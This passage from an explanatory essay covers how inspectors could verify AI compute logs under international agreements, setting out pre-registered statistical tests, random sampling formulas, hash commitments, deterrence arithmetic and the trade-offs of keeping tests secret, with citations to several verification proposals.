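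An inspector may notice a strange pattern that no planned test covers. Testing for it on the same rows would overstate the evidence, but the inspector can look for it in weeks that nobody has examined. If it appears there too, it probably isn't a coincidence, though it could still be a lasting quirk of the cluster, which would affect both sets of weeks.

### A procedure for inspections

The inspector can reduce these problems by settling the procedure before receiving the log:

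1. Write down which tests to run, on which columns and periods, and what counts as a failure.
2. Choose reference logs from clusters with similar chips, schedulers and work, and apply the same filters to them as to the questioned log.
3. Run the tests on genuine logs and adjust the cut-offs until the overall share of false alarms is acceptable.
4. Run the same tests on the questioned log and report every result, including the passes.
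5. If the log fails, describe the oddity to the operator and ask for an explanation.
6. If the explanation doesn't hold up, examine the original records behind the suspicious rows and a random sample of others, and re-run some of the work.

A good explanation predicts something else that the inspector can check. For example, if the operator says a timer made the daily job counts too even, the log should contain an account that submits the same number of jobs every day.

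Failing to explain an old oddity isn't proof of guilt, as the Imanishi-Kari decision recognized, but refusing to provide records is more suspicious. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for monitoring large training runs and argues that refusing to cooperate would itself indicate guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

For the final step, the inspector needs to know how many records to sample. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the standard formula. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

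P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding a false record if 1% of records are false. If only 0.1% are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the log. These figures assume that a check always detects a false record. If a check detects one only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance when 1% of records are false.

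Sampling rows with equal probability would be a poor way to find a hidden training run, because a single row can represent so much work. In a log of 20,000 jobs, a sample of 300 rows has a 1.5% chance of including any particular job. If that job accounts for 1% of the chip time and the inspector samples rows in proportion to their chip-hours, the chance rises to 95%. However, this method would miss a run that the operator had disguised as a very small job, so the inspector should also check the total chip time against power or energy records.

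The inspector also has to decide how strongly to respond while the evidence is unclear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists several responses, from mild to severe. The inspector could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious facility more closely, or use more intrusive methods, such as reading the operator's code. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the operator shut down some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

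Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, which could deter an operator from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. Imposing one after a single failed test would be unfair. In the example, about 86% of the flagged logs are genuine, so most of the penalties would fall on honest operators. Asking for an explanation does much less harm, so the inspector can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

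### What current proposals rely on

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly look for evidence an operator can't easily rewrite. Baker and colleagues describe six possible sources: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, although much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested.

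Plausibility checks are treated as supplements because an operator could get around them. One such check is whether a company's reported work makes sense for that company. A major AI company would look suspicious if it reported using $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, so the check could catch some relabelled jobs.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a distribution test for training data instead of job logs, using an idea from codebreaking. The inspector would compare the frequencies of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) with those expected for the type of data the operator claims to have used. Baker and colleagues caution that honestly reported datasets can look unusual because of differences in language or region, or because developers have invented a new kind of synthetic data.

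A weak check can still be useful if evading it exposes the operator to a stronger one. Baker and colleagues give the example of a country that hides a data center underwater to avoid satellites. The country may have to hire one of the few companies with experience in such work, whose employees could report it. Similarly, an operator might need several engineers to forge a log that passes every statistical test, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

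*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests one scheme with two main parts. Operators would install simple verification hardware in their data centers, and a separate data center that both sides had inspected would run confidential checks. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator could manipulate or filter its records unless the inspector can also verify the systems that hold them. The operator might even keep a second, secret system. They propose collecting several kinds of evidence at once, including power use, heat and sound, because each additional source makes tampering harder to hide.

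Other proposals would restrict the hardware itself. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Scher and Thiergart consider arranging chips so that prohibited work would cost about 100 times as much. This would limit large training runs even if the operator's log was inaccurate, but the inspector would have to confirm that the chips stayed arranged that way.

Cankaya's proposal relies least on the operator's own account. Devices on the network would record hashes of all the data entering and leaving groups of AI servers. A hash commits the operator to the data without revealing them. The operator would keep the data and could add a manifest, a list of claims about what the servers were doing at each moment. The inspector would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a sealed computer system that repeats the work. The manifest resembles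 a job log, but the inspector would check its claims rather than accept them as evidence.

The proposal doesn't include a distribution test for logs. The closest thing is an AI inspector built by Hausenloy and Li, which used readings of power, utilization, memory and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. Distribution tests could help an inspector choose some of the records to check, but they couldn't replace the random sample, because the formula above applies only to records chosen at random.

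False alarms would remain a problem even with this stronger evidence. Cankaya notes that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changes a single bit. The agreement will collapse if the inspector treats every fault as a violation, but operators have less reason to fear detection if they can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system to find its usual false alarms, and agreeing in advance on an investigation that attributes the problem to either error or malice. The working paper does not specify the details of that investigation.

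Cankaya also uses a simple model of deterrence, in which cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

In practice, a forgery counts as detected only if the inspector can prove it. If a test flags 80% of forgeries but investigators can prove only a quarter of those, the chance of detection is 20%. To deter forgery, the penalty would then have to be more than five times the gain.

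### Whether to keep the tests secret

Shavit points out that an operator is at a disadvantage if it has to commit to a record before knowing how the inspector will check it. The inspector could build a collection of secret tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps secret some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Even if each test is imperfect, the risk of failing an unexpected one might discourage cheating.

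Making an operator commit to its logs early makes forgery harder, even if the tests are public. An operator who prepares six months of logs at once can keep revising them until they pass. If the operator must send the inspector a hash of the log every night, it can't change Monday's entries on Friday to hide an inconsistency. But the hash doesn't show that the entries were true when the operator made them.

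Cankaya adds that inspectors could recheck stored records with newer software, so a forger would have to guess which patterns future tests might find. But every new test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the inspector should first run it on archived genuine logs and include it when correcting for the number of tests.

Secrecy helps only to the extent that the operator can't guess the tests. The digit tests are well known, so little about them would be secret except the cut-offs. It is harder to predict which relationships between columns the inspector will check, because there are so many, but an operator who edits genuine records may preserve those relationships without knowing which ones are checked. Secrecy also weakens over time, because every question the inspector asks gives the operator a clue about the tests.

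Secret tests are hard to challenge. An operator who knows only that its log failed can't show that the inspector used an unsuitable reference log or overlooked a time limit. In the Imanishi-Kari case, the defense could contest the statistics only because it knew how investigators had calculated them. Outsiders also can't measure a secret test's false-positive rate or tell whether the inspector invented the test after seeing the log.

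Baker and colleagues suggest making some methods public, so that experts can look for weaknesses, and keeping others confidential. Harack and colleagues would instead have both sides verify the hardware and software that carry out the checks, but keep at least some of the data used to judge compliance completely secret.

An inspector could also commit to secret tests the same way the operator commits to a log. Before receiving the log, the inspector would write down the tests and cut-offs and give the operator a hash of the document. In a dispute, a neutral reviewer could read the document and check that it matched the hash. A match would prove that the inspector had not changed the tests afterwards, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether the tests were sound.

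The operator has less need to see a secret test if the inspector uses it only to decide where to look. Suppose a secret test flags 20 training jobs with an unusual relationship between power and temperature. The inspector could ask for the saved checkpoints from those jobs, mixed with checkpoints from 20 other jobs chosen at random, and repeat part of the training. If the results didn't match, the operator could examine and dispute the mismatch without learning why the inspector chose those jobs.
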